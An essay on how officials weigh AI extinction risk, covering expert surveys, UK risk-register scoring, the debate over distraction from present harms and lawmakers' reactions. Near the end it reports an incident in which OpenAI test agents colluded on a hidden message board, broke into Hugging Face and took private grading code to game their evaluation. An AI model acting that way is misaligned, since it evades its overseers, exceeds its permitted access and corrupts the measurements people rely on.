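These figures differ partly because the questions differed. A 10% chance over a decade implies an annual risk more than twenty times as high as a 3% chance over a century does, though the two may sound fairly close. An official who remembers only that "experts say 10%" could be thinking of a costly cyberattack or of the end of humanity.

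### Why experts disagree

Experts give very different probabilities even for the same event. The survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, with Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher who thinks it is effectively zero.

Field surveyed 111 AI researchers and engineers and found that their opinions formed two clusters. Those who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch off a system that misbehaved, and that others overstated the catastrophic risks. The rest saw advanced AI as an agent that might come to protect itself and resist control. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers gave an average of 1.29 to the claim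 that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 2.93 among academics.

The two groups also knew different things. Of all the experts, 63% had either never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. It is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things along the way, such as their own survival. The least worried experts were the least familiar with such ideas. Perhaps they would worry more if they read more, or perhaps people who find the arguments weak don't spend time studying them. The safety researchers knew somewhat less about ordinary machine learning.

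The survey is too small to settle which explanation is right. Only 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and about ten of the 111 respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme. But at least a fifth of the experts must have thought both that catastrophic risks from AI were overstated and that technical researchers should be concerned about them, since 43% held the first view and 77% the second.

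An official who mostly meets academics could therefore end up with a very different probability from one who mostly meets safety researchers, even if both faithfully follow the advice they receive.

### What a probability of 10% changes

If the chance of extinction is 10%, the expected loss is 800 million lives, counting only people now alive. An official who believed that figure could support expensive laws without being frightened or confused. Saeri and colleagues point out that under many risk-management systems, a 10% chance over five years of even their much smaller catastrophe would count as intolerable, and someone would probably be required to reduce it.

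Bias also distorts judgment less at 10% than at much smaller probabilities. By the prospect theory formula given earlier, people treat a 10% chance of a loss as though it were 17%, which is less than double. If the formula holds for much smaller risks, they treat a one-in-a-million chance as though it were about 70 times larger. A strong response from an official who believes the smaller figure therefore needs explaining. Probability neglect is one possibility. Another is that the official believes extinction is so bad that even a tiny chance justifies great sacrifices, which is a moral position rather than an error about probability.

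The useful comparison is between an official's actions and their beliefs about the risk. An official who puts the risk at one in a million and opposes a costly ban is being consistent, as is one who puts it at 10% and supports the ban. An official who accepts 10% and does nothing is harder to explain, unless they think that no available policy would help or that acting would hurt their career. Two officials are not biased just because they disagree about the number, particularly when Hinton and LeCun disagree about it too.

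An official's estimate can still come from a bias. An official might choose a very low figure because extinction is hard to imagine, or a high one after watching a frightening interview. Others might reject every figure because they agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that nobody can justify one. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would have to ask officials how they reached their estimates and what evidence would change them. Ministers rarely publish either, but the British government has a procedure that requires officials to write down their judgments about other disasters.

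### How the National Risk Register scores a disaster

The British government keeps a classified assessment of the most serious risks to the country and publishes a version of it as the National Risk Register. The latest edition, *National Risk Register 2026*, came out on 14 July 2026. It covers 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios, from floods to a nuclear exchange between other countries that starts through miscalculation.

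For each risk, officials first write a reasonable worst-case scenario. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines this as the worst plausible version of a risk "after excluding highly unlikely extremes". They then estimate the chance that this scenario will happen at least once within a fixed period, which is five years for accidents and natural hazards and two years for deliberate attacks. The chance gives a likelihood score:

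- 1 for less than 0.2%
- 2 for 0.2% to 1%
- 3 for 1% to 5%
- 4 for 5% to 25%
- 5 for more than 25%

Officials also give the scenario an impact score from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic). They consider seven kinds of harm, including deaths, economic costs and damage to essential services, and the most severe ones determine the score. For a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, they assume that up to half the population falls ill. They rate its impact as catastrophic and its likelihood at 5% to 25%.

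When British officials prepare a reasonable worst-case scenario, they separately estimate how likely the severe event is and use that estimate to compare it with other events, so despite its name, the scenario has little in common with Cheney's one percent doctrine.

The government does not score extinction from AI on this scale, but the experts' figures give a rough idea of the score it would get. The table spreads each figure evenly over the period it covers. If the danger grows as AI improves, less of it would fall in the next five years, and the scores could be lower.

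| Estimate of extinction from AI | Equivalent chance over five years | Likelihood score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% in a decade | About 5.1% | 4 |
| 3% this century | About 0.2% | 1 or 2 |
| One in a million in a decade | One in two million | 1 |

The impact score would presumably be 5 in every case. An official who accepted Hubinger's figure would put extinction from AI in the same box as a new pandemic. The British government has responded to that risk with a strategy running to 2030 and the largest national exercise of its kind ever held. A comparable effort on AI would be ordinary practice for a risk with those scores.

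### Where the government puts AI

AI has no such scores because officials classify it as a chronic risk, a long-term problem that gradually harms the country, like climate change or antibiotic resistance. They score only acute risks, which are sudden events that require an emergency response. When they update the register, they must consider how AI could make acute risks worse, for instance by making cyberattacks faster and easier to launch.

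The UK government published its first separate assessment of chronic risks, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, in July 2025. The *Chronic Risks Analysis* describes 26 risks and explains that assessments based on probability work less well for widespread, lasting problems. Officials used workshops and imagined futures instead. The entry on AI covers biased decisions, fraud, disinformation, job losses, cyberattacks and an international arms race, and mentions that AI might help someone design a biological weapon. It does not mention loss of control or extinction.

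The government does list loss of control as a risk elsewhere. In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next register would include it. The Cabinet Office minister Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the science and technology department keeps its own register of AI risks, which includes loss-of-control scenarios. Jarvis did not say how likely the department thinks they are, so the public record doesn't show whether officials judged the risk carefully or only listed it.

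Calling AI a chronic risk makes sense for job losses and disinformation, which build up over years, but less sense for loss of control, which could happen suddenly. Officials already divide other subjects this way, treating the spread of digital platforms as a chronic problem and a sudden failure of digital systems as an acute one. They could likewise score a particular AI emergency as an acute risk while keeping AI in general on the chronic list.

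### What Covid-19 revealed about the method

Pandemic planning shows that officials can take a risk seriously and still prepare for the wrong version of it. According to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026), an influenza pandemic was the top risk on the British risk register from 2008 to 2020. But the plans did not anticipate a disease like Covid-19, which people could spread without having symptoms. The first report of the official Covid-19 Inquiry, published in July 2024, concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. It recommended that officials consider a range of scenarios for each risk rather than just one.

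Officials had ranked a pandemic above every other risk, so this failure doesn't fit the idea that they ignore rare disasters. It looks more like what Robert Kates found on flood plains, where people treated the worst flood they had known as the worst possible. Influenza had caused the best-known pandemics of the previous century, so it was the natural example to plan around.

In a 2021 report on extreme risks, a House of Lords committee examined the government's method. Drawing partly on that report, Mengesha and colleagues object that the classified assessment leaves out new risks that are more than two years away, or that have less than a one-in-100,000 chance of happening in a year. They argue that this excludes the kind of unfamiliar danger that advanced AI could bring.

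A 10% chance of extinction within a decade is about 1% a year, roughly 1,000 times the minimum likelihood, so an official who believed Hubinger could not use that minimum to leave AI out. The time limit is a bigger obstacle, because a danger that is negligible for two years and serious in eight would never qualify. The government has partly dealt with this by lengthening the period from two years to five, though only for risks that nobody causes on purpose, according to Professional Security's *UK risk register digest*. The longer period would presumably apply to an AI that escaped by accident, but not to a terrorist attack with a weapon made using AI.

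Officials have made other changes since the pandemic. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) reports that they now update the classified assessment continuously, and that panels of experts with independent chairs review the risks. Their pandemic planning covers all five routes by which diseases spread. In 2026, for the first time, they appointed a team to challenge the government's assessment of how well it could respond to emergencies. But each risk in the 2026 register still has one reasonable worst-case scenario. Officials are reviewing whether to use several, and will not apply the results until 2027.

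### Whether the procedure corrects the biases

The scoring system guards fairly well against probability neglect. Officials must estimate a likelihood for every acute risk, however frightening, and place it beside less dramatic risks. Each boundary between the likelihood scores is five times the one before, so a 0.5% chance and a 10% chance get different scores. Because the estimate is explicit, other experts can challenge it.

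The protection is weaker at the ends of the scale. Chances of one in 600 and one in 100,000 both score 1, although the first is more than 150 times the second. Officials also give a national power cut the highest impact score, so they could not score the death of everybody in the country any higher. Anyone who relied on the scores alone would have no reason to treat extinction differently from a national power cut. That is close to scope neglect, though officials can also read the full description of each risk.

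The procedure does less to correct the availability heuristic. Guidance released in evidence by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) told officials to base each scenario on suitable background information, such as intelligence reports, accurate datasets or historical precedent. This is a sensible guard against invented disasters, but it makes scenarios easier to write for events that have happened before. Extinction from AI has no precedent and no dataset. Officials also have to exclude "highly unlikely extremes", so they need a rough idea of a scenario's probability before deciding whether it belongs in the assessment. If they think extinction is far-fetched because nothing like it has happened, they can leave it out without having to defend an estimate.

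Some changes in the 2026 register follow recent events. Officials added a failure of digital systems after the worldwide IT outage of July 2024, and a cyberattack on water supplies after reports of real attacks. They also revised the entry on power cuts after the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. The availability heuristic would produce changes like these, but so would good analysis, since each event was evidence about what can go wrong. A list dominated by one recent disaster would be a clearer sign of bias. Mengesha and colleagues give an American example from the 2000s, when 12 of the federal government's 15 emergency planning scenarios involved terrorism.

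But the British register also includes hazards that haven't happened, such as an unknown pathogen and a nuclear exchange. Officials couldn't estimate the likelihood of either simply by counting past cases. Both resemble past events, such as earlier pandemics and cold war near misses, while human extinction does not. The procedure therefore seems to favour hazards that resemble something familiar, as well as those with a long record.

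The workshops used for chronic risks could help, because participants imagine futures instead of counting past events. In its advice to organisations on running them, the UK government suggests an exercise in which people reject nothing as too improbable. But it also warns against "overly utopian or dystopian perspectives" and recommends steering the discussion back if it goes to either extreme. That probably improves discussion of most subjects, but it could also discourage people from raising extinction.

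Mengesha and colleagues propose avoiding the probabilities. They would collect a wide range of AI emergencies, including some very unlikely ones, and ask what the government would need to be able to do in each. In a small trial, they rated 13 of a planned 65 abilities and found that some loss-of-control scenarios needed as many as 12 of them, so lacking one could make the whole response fail. They treat these results as provisional because they made the ratings themselves and no more than two people rated each ability.

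Their method would stop officials from dropping a scenario just because nobody could estimate its probability. But officials would still need some view of how likely the scenario is to decide how much to spend on it compared with floods or pandemics. The British government prepares for consequences that many disasters share, such as power cuts and overwhelmed hospitals. These plans would help after an AI disaster that most people survived, but only prevention or very early containment would help against extinction.

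## Whether present harms crowd out warnings of extinction

The British government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* discusses fraud, disinformation and job losses from AI but not loss of control. Some people would call those priorities sensible, arguing that frightening talk of extinction distracts officials from present harms, the damage AI already does. Others argue that present harms are so much easier to recall that officials have no attention left for extinction. Both arguments depend on the availability heuristic and on the assumption that officials can only care about so much at once.

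### The distraction argument

The Communications and Digital Committee of Britain's House of Lords made the distraction argument in its report *Large language models and generative AI* (2024). After hearing 41 expert witnesses, the committee concluded that concerns about existential risk, meaning a global threat to human life, were "exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate priorities". It was more worried that AI was already making it easier and cheaper to carry out cyberattacks and terrorism and to produce child sexual abuse material and disinformation, and that AI could deepen discrimination.

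The committee took some large dangers seriously. It thought a catastrophe that killed more than 1,000 people in Britain was unlikely within three years but could not rule one out, and it wanted compulsory safety tests for the riskiest models. It also thought ministers were neglecting AI's benefits, and part of its complaint was that fear was distracting them from economic growth.

The committee thought it "highly likely" that no existential risk would materialise within a decade, but it gave no figure. Taken literally, that could leave a 5% or even a 10% chance that one would, which would be an enormous expected loss. The committee presumably meant a much smaller chance, since it also wrote of a "remote chance". Its inquiry covered only the following three years, and over so short a period most of the AI problems that deserve a committee's time are bound to be present harms.

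The science writer Philip Ball made the argument more angrily after Jacob Coxon's resignation and Evan Hubinger's estimate in September 2026. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) called for urgent laws against fraud, AI-generated child pornography, breaches of artists' copyright and deepfakes that undermine democracy. He accepts that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere, but he agrees with the science policy expert Jack Stilgoe that talk of extinction can be a convenient smokescreen for these dangers, whether or not anyone intends it.

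Ball also thinks the warnings shift responsibility away from companies. News reports described OpenAI's AI as having "gone rogue" when it broke into Hugging Face. He cites computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who pointed out that the usual safeguards against hacking had been turned off and that engineers had accidentally left the AI a route to the internet. In his October essay, Ball wrote that people assume the industry's staff know best because they build the technology.

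This differs from a shortage of attention, because a minister could spend every day on AI and still blame the technology for a company's carelessness. But extinction warnings don't have to excuse companies, and Coxon's warning accused two of them by name.

The argument that extinction warnings distract from present harms dates back to at least 2023, when the editors of *Nature*, quoted in the reply *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". One common version holds that extinction talk increases hype and investment, which then draw attention away from real harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each step. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and it could also have caused the worry about extinction. More investment would not necessarily stop people from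 dealing with present harms. Executives who resist regulation and promote self-regulation could well be a distraction, but it is unclear whether extinction warnings made them prominent.

### The finite pool of worry

Psychologists call the idea that one fear displaces another the "finite pool of worry". In *Experience-based and description-based perceptions of long-term risk* (2006), the climate paper discussed earlier, Elke Weber advised raising concern about global warming carefully, in case people became less concerned about other risks. If she was right, an official anxious about deepfakes and job losses would worry less about extinction.

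Covid-19 let researchers test whether a new worry crowds out an old one. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020 for *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19*. Respondents rated the seriousness of climate change in four ways, and three of the ratings did not change significantly. The fourth, its seriousness for "you and your family", fell by a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. After three months of lockdown, 55% thought climate change was the bigger threat to the world's future and 33% chose Covid.

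People did talk about climate change much less early in the pandemic. Evensen and colleagues found that the share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% before the pandemic to 0.064% in its first months. *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (Spisak, State and colleagues, 2022) found that Facebook users in the United States shared 80% fewer links about the subject as Covid spread in spring 2020. Sharing recovered briefly that autumn, during record wildfires.

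Smirnov and Hsieh (2022), in *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry*, found that people posted fewer tweets about climate change when Covid cases and deaths were higher, and took this as support for the hypothesis. But tweets are better evidence of what people pay attention to than of what worries them. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, measured attention and worry separately in the United States, Italy and China. As people worried more about Covid, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry about it less. An early poster on the same project, based on about 20,000 survey responses, reported that people whose worry about Covid rose tended to become more worried about climate change too.

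Evensen and colleagues do cite earlier research finding that the 2008 recession displaced concern about the climate, and *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* reports that climate worry has fallen during armed conflicts. Still, the pandemic studies make it more plausible that people have a finite pool of attention than a finite pool of worry.

That distinction is little help to anyone trying to warn officials, because a minister may remain privately worried about extinction and never get round to dealing with it. It is harder to say how strong the effect would be for AI. Deepfakes have never dominated public life as Covid did, so they should displace less. But Evensen and colleagues suspect that concern about climate change survived the pandemic because it had become permanent for many people, and concern about extinction from AI may not have.

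### Testing extinction headlines

The best evidence on the distraction argument is Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to report only convenient results.

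The catastrophic headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The table shows the effect of the same headlines on people's ratings of immediate harms, compared with the control group. The last column adjusts for the large number of hypotheses tested.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Probability of a result this large by chance |
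|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 1% |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 22% |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 56% |
| Likelihood within ten years | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 37% |
| Likelihood within ten years | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 71% |
| Impact if they happened | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 5.1% |
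| Impact if they happened | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 67% |

Only the fall of 0.42 points supports the distraction argument. It narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance and did not appear again in the larger third experiment. Most of the other changes were small increases that could easily be due to chance. Participants in every group also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than catastrophic ones.

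However, they rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally. This looks like the scope neglect described earlier, although a ten-point scale leaves little room to rate a global catastrophe as far worse than biased decisions.

The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites the study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That overstates the result, because participants rated each danger separately and could rate them all highly without having to choose between them. They also read five headlines once, whereas officials hear about AI for months. Hoes herself made a weaker claim, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

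### What happens when people have to choose

Results were less even in a survey that made people choose between dangers. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The survey tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person saw four at random, chose the most and least compelling, and repeated this 15 times.

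Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children, then weapons of mass destruction, then inequality and mental health. Extinction came last overall and last or second to last with most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of the six themes.

Trippenbach and colleagues are advocates who work for campaigning and policy organisations, believe that AI could cause extinction, and want the public to demand laws that reduce the risk. They suggest that people tend to avoid reminders of death and struggle to engage with dangers outside their own experience. They recommend deliberately using the availability heuristic by talking about harms that people can easily picture. As evidence, they note that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

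The ranking depends on the particular messages tested. One odd sentence about an AI therapist pulled the whole mental health theme down the ranking, and three different sentences about extinction might have done better. Respondents were also only saying what would move them, which is easier than acting. In focus groups, participants who cared deeply about jobs rarely thought of them as a political matter and tended to see retraining as their own responsibility. The survey took place in October 2025, before the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation brought extinction back into the news.

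Both studies can be right. Reading about extinction may leave people just as concerned about bias and fraud, while a politician who has time for only one speech on AI would win more support by talking about jobs. That politician might choose that topic to win votes, even if they find extinction just as easy to imagine.

### Time, staff and money

Neither study included officials as a group or measured what governments do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, and argues that they count against distraction in individuals but leave open how distraction affects funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Even civil servants who worry about both kinds of risk have to divide their working time between them. The paper also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can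 make documented harms less visible.

Parliament's handling of the Lords report shows how scarce parliamentary time can be. The committee published the report on 2 February 2024 and wanted faster action on immediate risks. According to UK Parliament's *Large language models* (2023), the government replied three months later. A general election followed in July, and the Lords did not debate the report until 21 November, according to Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024). Extinction had little to do with that delay, because every subject had to share the same limited time.

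The committee's report also contains some of the best evidence that attention to extreme risks changed a government's priorities. In April 2023 ministers announced £100 million for a taskforce to build up British AI and encourage its safe adoption. By November they had turned it into the AI Safety Institute, with about £400 million to spend by the end of the decade. In between, they disbanded two advisory bodies with broader remits, the AI Council and the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. The minister responsible said they did this to be more agile, not because they had lost interest in responsible innovation.

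Meanwhile, work on everyday regulation went slowly. In March 2023 the government promised central teams to help existing regulators deal with AI. Eight months later, regulators told the committee they did not know what was happening with the teams. The teams had 23 staff in total. Britain's equality regulator, which would have to deal with discrimination by AI, had no AI governance specialists or data scientists and said it lacked the funding to hire them. Over the same period, the government took less than five months to announce and hold an international AI safety summit. The committee blamed the slow progress on "prioritisation choices".

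The spending figures are even more lopsided, but they overstate the imbalance. The institute had £35.5 million for 2023–24, almost 90 times the £400,000 for a government competition for ideas on making AI fairer. But that competition was only one of several programmes. The institute also covered cyberattacks and biological weapons, and a civil servant told the committee that it would examine harms to society and employ ethicists. Only 13% of its budget that year, or about £4.8 million, was for running costs such as salaries, so it was taking fewer people from other work than its total budget implies.

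It is also unclear what the institute displaced. The taskforce it replaced had been set up mainly to promote British AI, so the institute most clearly displaced that promotion rather than work on discrimination or fraud. Not every regulator lacked experts. The communications regulator had 60 data scientists and machine learning experts, and the financial regulator had more than 75, which suggests that each regulator's own budget mattered a good deal. Nobody knows whether the equality regulator would have received more if ministers had never heard warnings of extinction. The episode makes some distraction from present harms plausible in Britain in 2023, but it is one case, and the committee that assembled the evidence was arguing for a change of priorities.

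American policy in the same year fits the distraction argument less well. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful systems to share safety test results, and also dealt with discrimination, fraud, privacy and jobs. Members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes and election interference while extinction warnings were in the news. Introducing a bill takes little effort, though, so the committee time each subject received would be a better measure of lawmakers' attention.

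A proper test would track staff, money and ministers' time in several countries before and after extinction warnings became prominent. If the warnings distracted officials from present harms, resources for those harms should fall, or grow more slowly than in countries where the warnings got less attention. If present harms crowd out concern about extinction, a scandal about deepfakes or chatbots should be followed by less work on loss of control. Researchers would need to separate new money from money taken from other AI work, because only the latter is evidence of crowding out.

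### Whether one worry can help another

Present harms might also make extinction warnings easier to believe. An official who has seen AI deceive voters or break into a computer system can more easily imagine it doing something worse. Campaigners have said that deepfakes made lawmakers more receptive to their warnings. An availability cascade could have the same effect if publicity about one danger makes others seem more plausible.

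The closest evidence again comes from Covid and the climate. In *The politics of intersecting crises*, Bergquist, De Roche and colleagues (2022) tested whether people treat two crises as rivals, as complements or as unrelated. In a panel of Canadians, local Covid levels had no detectable effect on how important people thought climate change was, though the study could have missed a small one. In that panel and three other surveys of Americans and Canadians, some people read a passage comparing how the two problems grow. Across all four surveys, the comparison made people more worried about climate change, but by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. This small effect gives some support to the idea that a familiar danger can make another one more worrying.

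Coxon tried a similar comparison when CNN asked how AI could cause extinction, pointing to the Hugging Face break-in. Ball found this wholly unconvincing and wrote that he could have made up the story himself. People who already think AI will become much more powerful may see a present harm as a first step towards extinction, while others may see it as an ordinary security failure. Such a harm could even reassure officials, as past floods reassure people on flood plains.

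Bergquist and colleagues also found that people wanted governments to deal with both crises together. Adding popular climate measures to a Covid relief package raised support for it by 12 points out of 100 in the United States and 14 in Canada, even when the package cost much more. A government could likewise put protections for children and safety tests for advanced AI into a single bill, which would need only one slot in a crowded parliamentary timetable. Trippenbach and colleagues hope for something like this when they recommend campaigning on jobs and children. The risk is that officials pass only the popular half, such as age limits for chatbots, and that voters who had asked for nothing more have little reason to complain.

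## What moved British and American leaders

The public record is the best available evidence of what moved these leaders, since nobody has run controlled experiments on prime ministers or presidents. Anyone can compare the dates on which leaders spoke and acted with what had happened just before. This comparison is a rough test because leaders choose their words for an audience and several things often happen in the same week.

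### From Bletchley Park to Paris

In November 2023, five months after the Center for AI Safety's statement, the British government brought 28 countries, including the United States and China, to a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. They signed a declaration accepting that the most advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

Within about a year both governments had turned towards growth and competition. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order on AI that Biden had issued just before the summit. The next month Britain and the United States declined to sign the declaration of another AI summit, in Paris, and Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. At a summit in India in February 2026, Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, said the Trump administration firmly opposed global AI governance, Bernama reported.

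British ministers still spoke of catastrophe. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference in 2025 that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and that it "must be avoided at all costs". Taken literally, that is close to Cheney's one percent doctrine. But a year later campaigners were still asking for the binding rules the government had promised for the most powerful AI systems.

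AI improved quickly throughout this period, so leaders' concern should have grown if they were responding only to evidence about what it could do. Availability fits the record better, because two years had passed without a disaster. Incentives also fit better, because both governments wanted investment and feared falling behind. However, elections had replaced both governments in the meantime, so the record is mostly a comparison of different people and provides little evidence about why any one leader might have changed their mind.

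### Briefing British parliamentarians

The most detailed account of how legislators react to an extinction warning comes from ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligent AI. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) describes meetings with more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. Just over a third were MPs, about as many sat in the House of Lords, and the rest belonged to the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

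About 80–85% of them were only somewhat familiar with AI, and had mostly used chatbots for small tasks such as help with a speech. One staffer said ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" The staffer judged the technology from personal use, which had turned up nothing alarming, much as people do in experiments on decisions from experience.

Lack of time may have mattered just as much. MPs typically had three to five staff, many of whom worked mainly on constituents' problems, so hardly anyone could spend long on AI. This resembles Posner's threshold of attention. Other parliamentarians doubted the warnings for reasons that had little to do with probability. One assumed that a company's board would stop any project that posed an unacceptable risk.

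When ControlAI first showed its campaign statement to some MPs and staffers, they predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". But one in three of the lawmakers García Martínez met signed it. The statement repeats the main claim of the 2023 warning, adds that superintelligent AI would endanger national and global security, and calls for binding regulation. García Martínez found that showing lawmakers the list of people who had signed the 2023 warning worked better than opening with the argument that AI could kill everyone. Some remarked on the names as they read ("Oh, there's even Bill Gates").

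These signatures suggest that many lawmakers had been unconcerned partly because nobody had explained the danger to them. They do not show whether lawmakers neglect probability, because the statement gives no probability and signing it costs no public money. Someone who thought the risk was one in a thousand could sign as reasonably as someone who thought it was one in ten.

A second account, García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, covers September 2024 to February 2026. Of 140 introductory briefings, 126 were with parliamentarians and 14 only with their staff. The first supporters were the hardest to win, because signing felt risky when no colleague had done it. Support grew steadily until it reached 40 to 50 people, then grew more quickly. Supporters introduced their colleagues, and MPs found it easier to sign once people they trusted had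 signed.

This may be what Kuran and Sunstein call an availability cascade, though a sound argument could spread in the same way. García Martínez also credits two outside causes, the spread of sexualised deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development. Deepfakes are a present harm that seems to have made lawmakers more curious about larger ones, while the pace of development is evidence about the technology.

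The published totals support the claim of faster growth for only part of the period. ControlAI had about 24 supporters by mid-May 2025 (one in three of 70 lawmakers), a gain of roughly four a month. It passed 100 around December, which implies about eleven a month from May. By 5 May 2026 it had 125, according to an assessment co-written by lgonza, a member of a volunteer community that works with ControlAI. Growth since December had therefore slowed to about five a month. The campaigners had begun to put more effort into debates and a ban by then, so the slowdown may not mean that interest had faded.

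Members of the House of Lords never face voters, so the list of supporters also provides a crude test of electoral incentives. Of the 125 supporters, 93 sat at Westminster, and lgonza reports that they were almost equally divided between the Commons and the Lords. ControlAI had briefed somewhat more MPs than peers, so peers were at least as willing to sign. That would be surprising if lawmakers signed mainly to please voters. Constituents sent more than 10,000 emails through ControlAI's website, but lgonza attributes only five to ten signatures to them.

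All of these figures come from a campaign group and its allies. lgonza acknowledges the conflict of interest, and compares ControlAI with eight other campaigns, such as one for a climate bill that won over about 45 parliamentarians a year. That comparison may show that ControlAI recruits quickly, but it doesn't show what the briefings changed. To measure that, ControlAI would need to compare the lawmakers it briefed with similar lawmakers who had not yet had a briefing. Lawmakers who accept a 45-minute meeting about AI are probably more open to the subject than those who ignore the invitation. ControlAI could therefore randomly assign some of those who accept to a waiting list, and ask both groups the same questions before briefing those on the list.

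Ministers hear a different mix of voices than backbenchers do, and ControlAI mostly met backbenchers. In official records from late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with the industry or its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. At the science and technology department, industry voices outnumbered all others by almost nine to one. Meeting companies is part of a minister's job, and the records don't show what anyone said. But a minister who learned about AI mainly from firms that sell it would hear a lot about its benefits, and could end up less worried than a well-briefed backbencher without being more biased.

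### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by the evaluator METR (2026), reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how OpenAI scored the test. According to an OpenAI account that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (2026), five agents also ran commands on the company's research computers and retrieved private grading code.

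OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". It was important evidence because people had temporarily lost control of a large group of AI agents, though nobody died and the agents were not trying to harm humanity. It was also easy to remember and retell. Sound judgment and availability would therefore both make leaders worry more afterwards. The near-miss studies suggest that some might worry less, because the damage was limited.

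Andy Burnham became prime minister in the same month, so he has no earlier statements in that office to compare with his later ones. In November he said it was "unbelievable" how quickly AI had grown as an issue since he took over. The break-in seems to have made little difference to Trump, at least in public. When he was asked two months later whether he had any concerns about AI causing human extinction, he replied, "No, I don't have any."

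Some legislators had acted before the break-in, so nothing that happened in the summer can have persuaded them. In March the Labour MP Alex Sobel and colleagues from several parties proposed amending a cybersecurity bill to let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI models in an emergency. ControlAI helped to draft the amendment.

### Coxon's resignation

By early September, legislators in both countries were promoting bills to ban superintelligent AI. Perrigo (2026) described the bills in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* at about midday Washington time on 8 September. News of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic broke just before eight that evening, according to The Daily Wire. The resignation therefore came too late to have encouraged the bills, though the break-in may have.

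Coxon's resignation got more people talking about extinction. Coxon's post warning that AI could kill everyone had been seen 175 million times by late September (Ahmed, 2026, *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*). On 14 September, as public alarm grew, a former Google DeepMind employee gave a similar warning (CNA, 2026, *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could 'kill all humans'*). By the next day, fears of extinction were "surging" (Brumfiel, 2026, *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat*).

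These events look much like an availability cascade, with reporters treating the growing alarm as news in itself. But the people who spoke up after Coxon may have held the same opinions for years and felt freer to express them. In that case, the public was learning something true about what AI researchers believe, even though no one had discovered anything new about the technology.

On 15 September more than 70 MPs and peers signed a letter asking Burnham to support Sobel's bill for a ban. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). Ministers frightened enough to ignore probability should have found a ban attractive after a week of headlines about human extinction. They may have rejected it because they thought extinction too unlikely, thought a British ban would be useless, or wanted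 to protect investment. Alarm was limited among legislators too. Fewer MPs and peers signed the letter than had signed ControlAI's milder statement by May, though a ban is a much bigger commitment.

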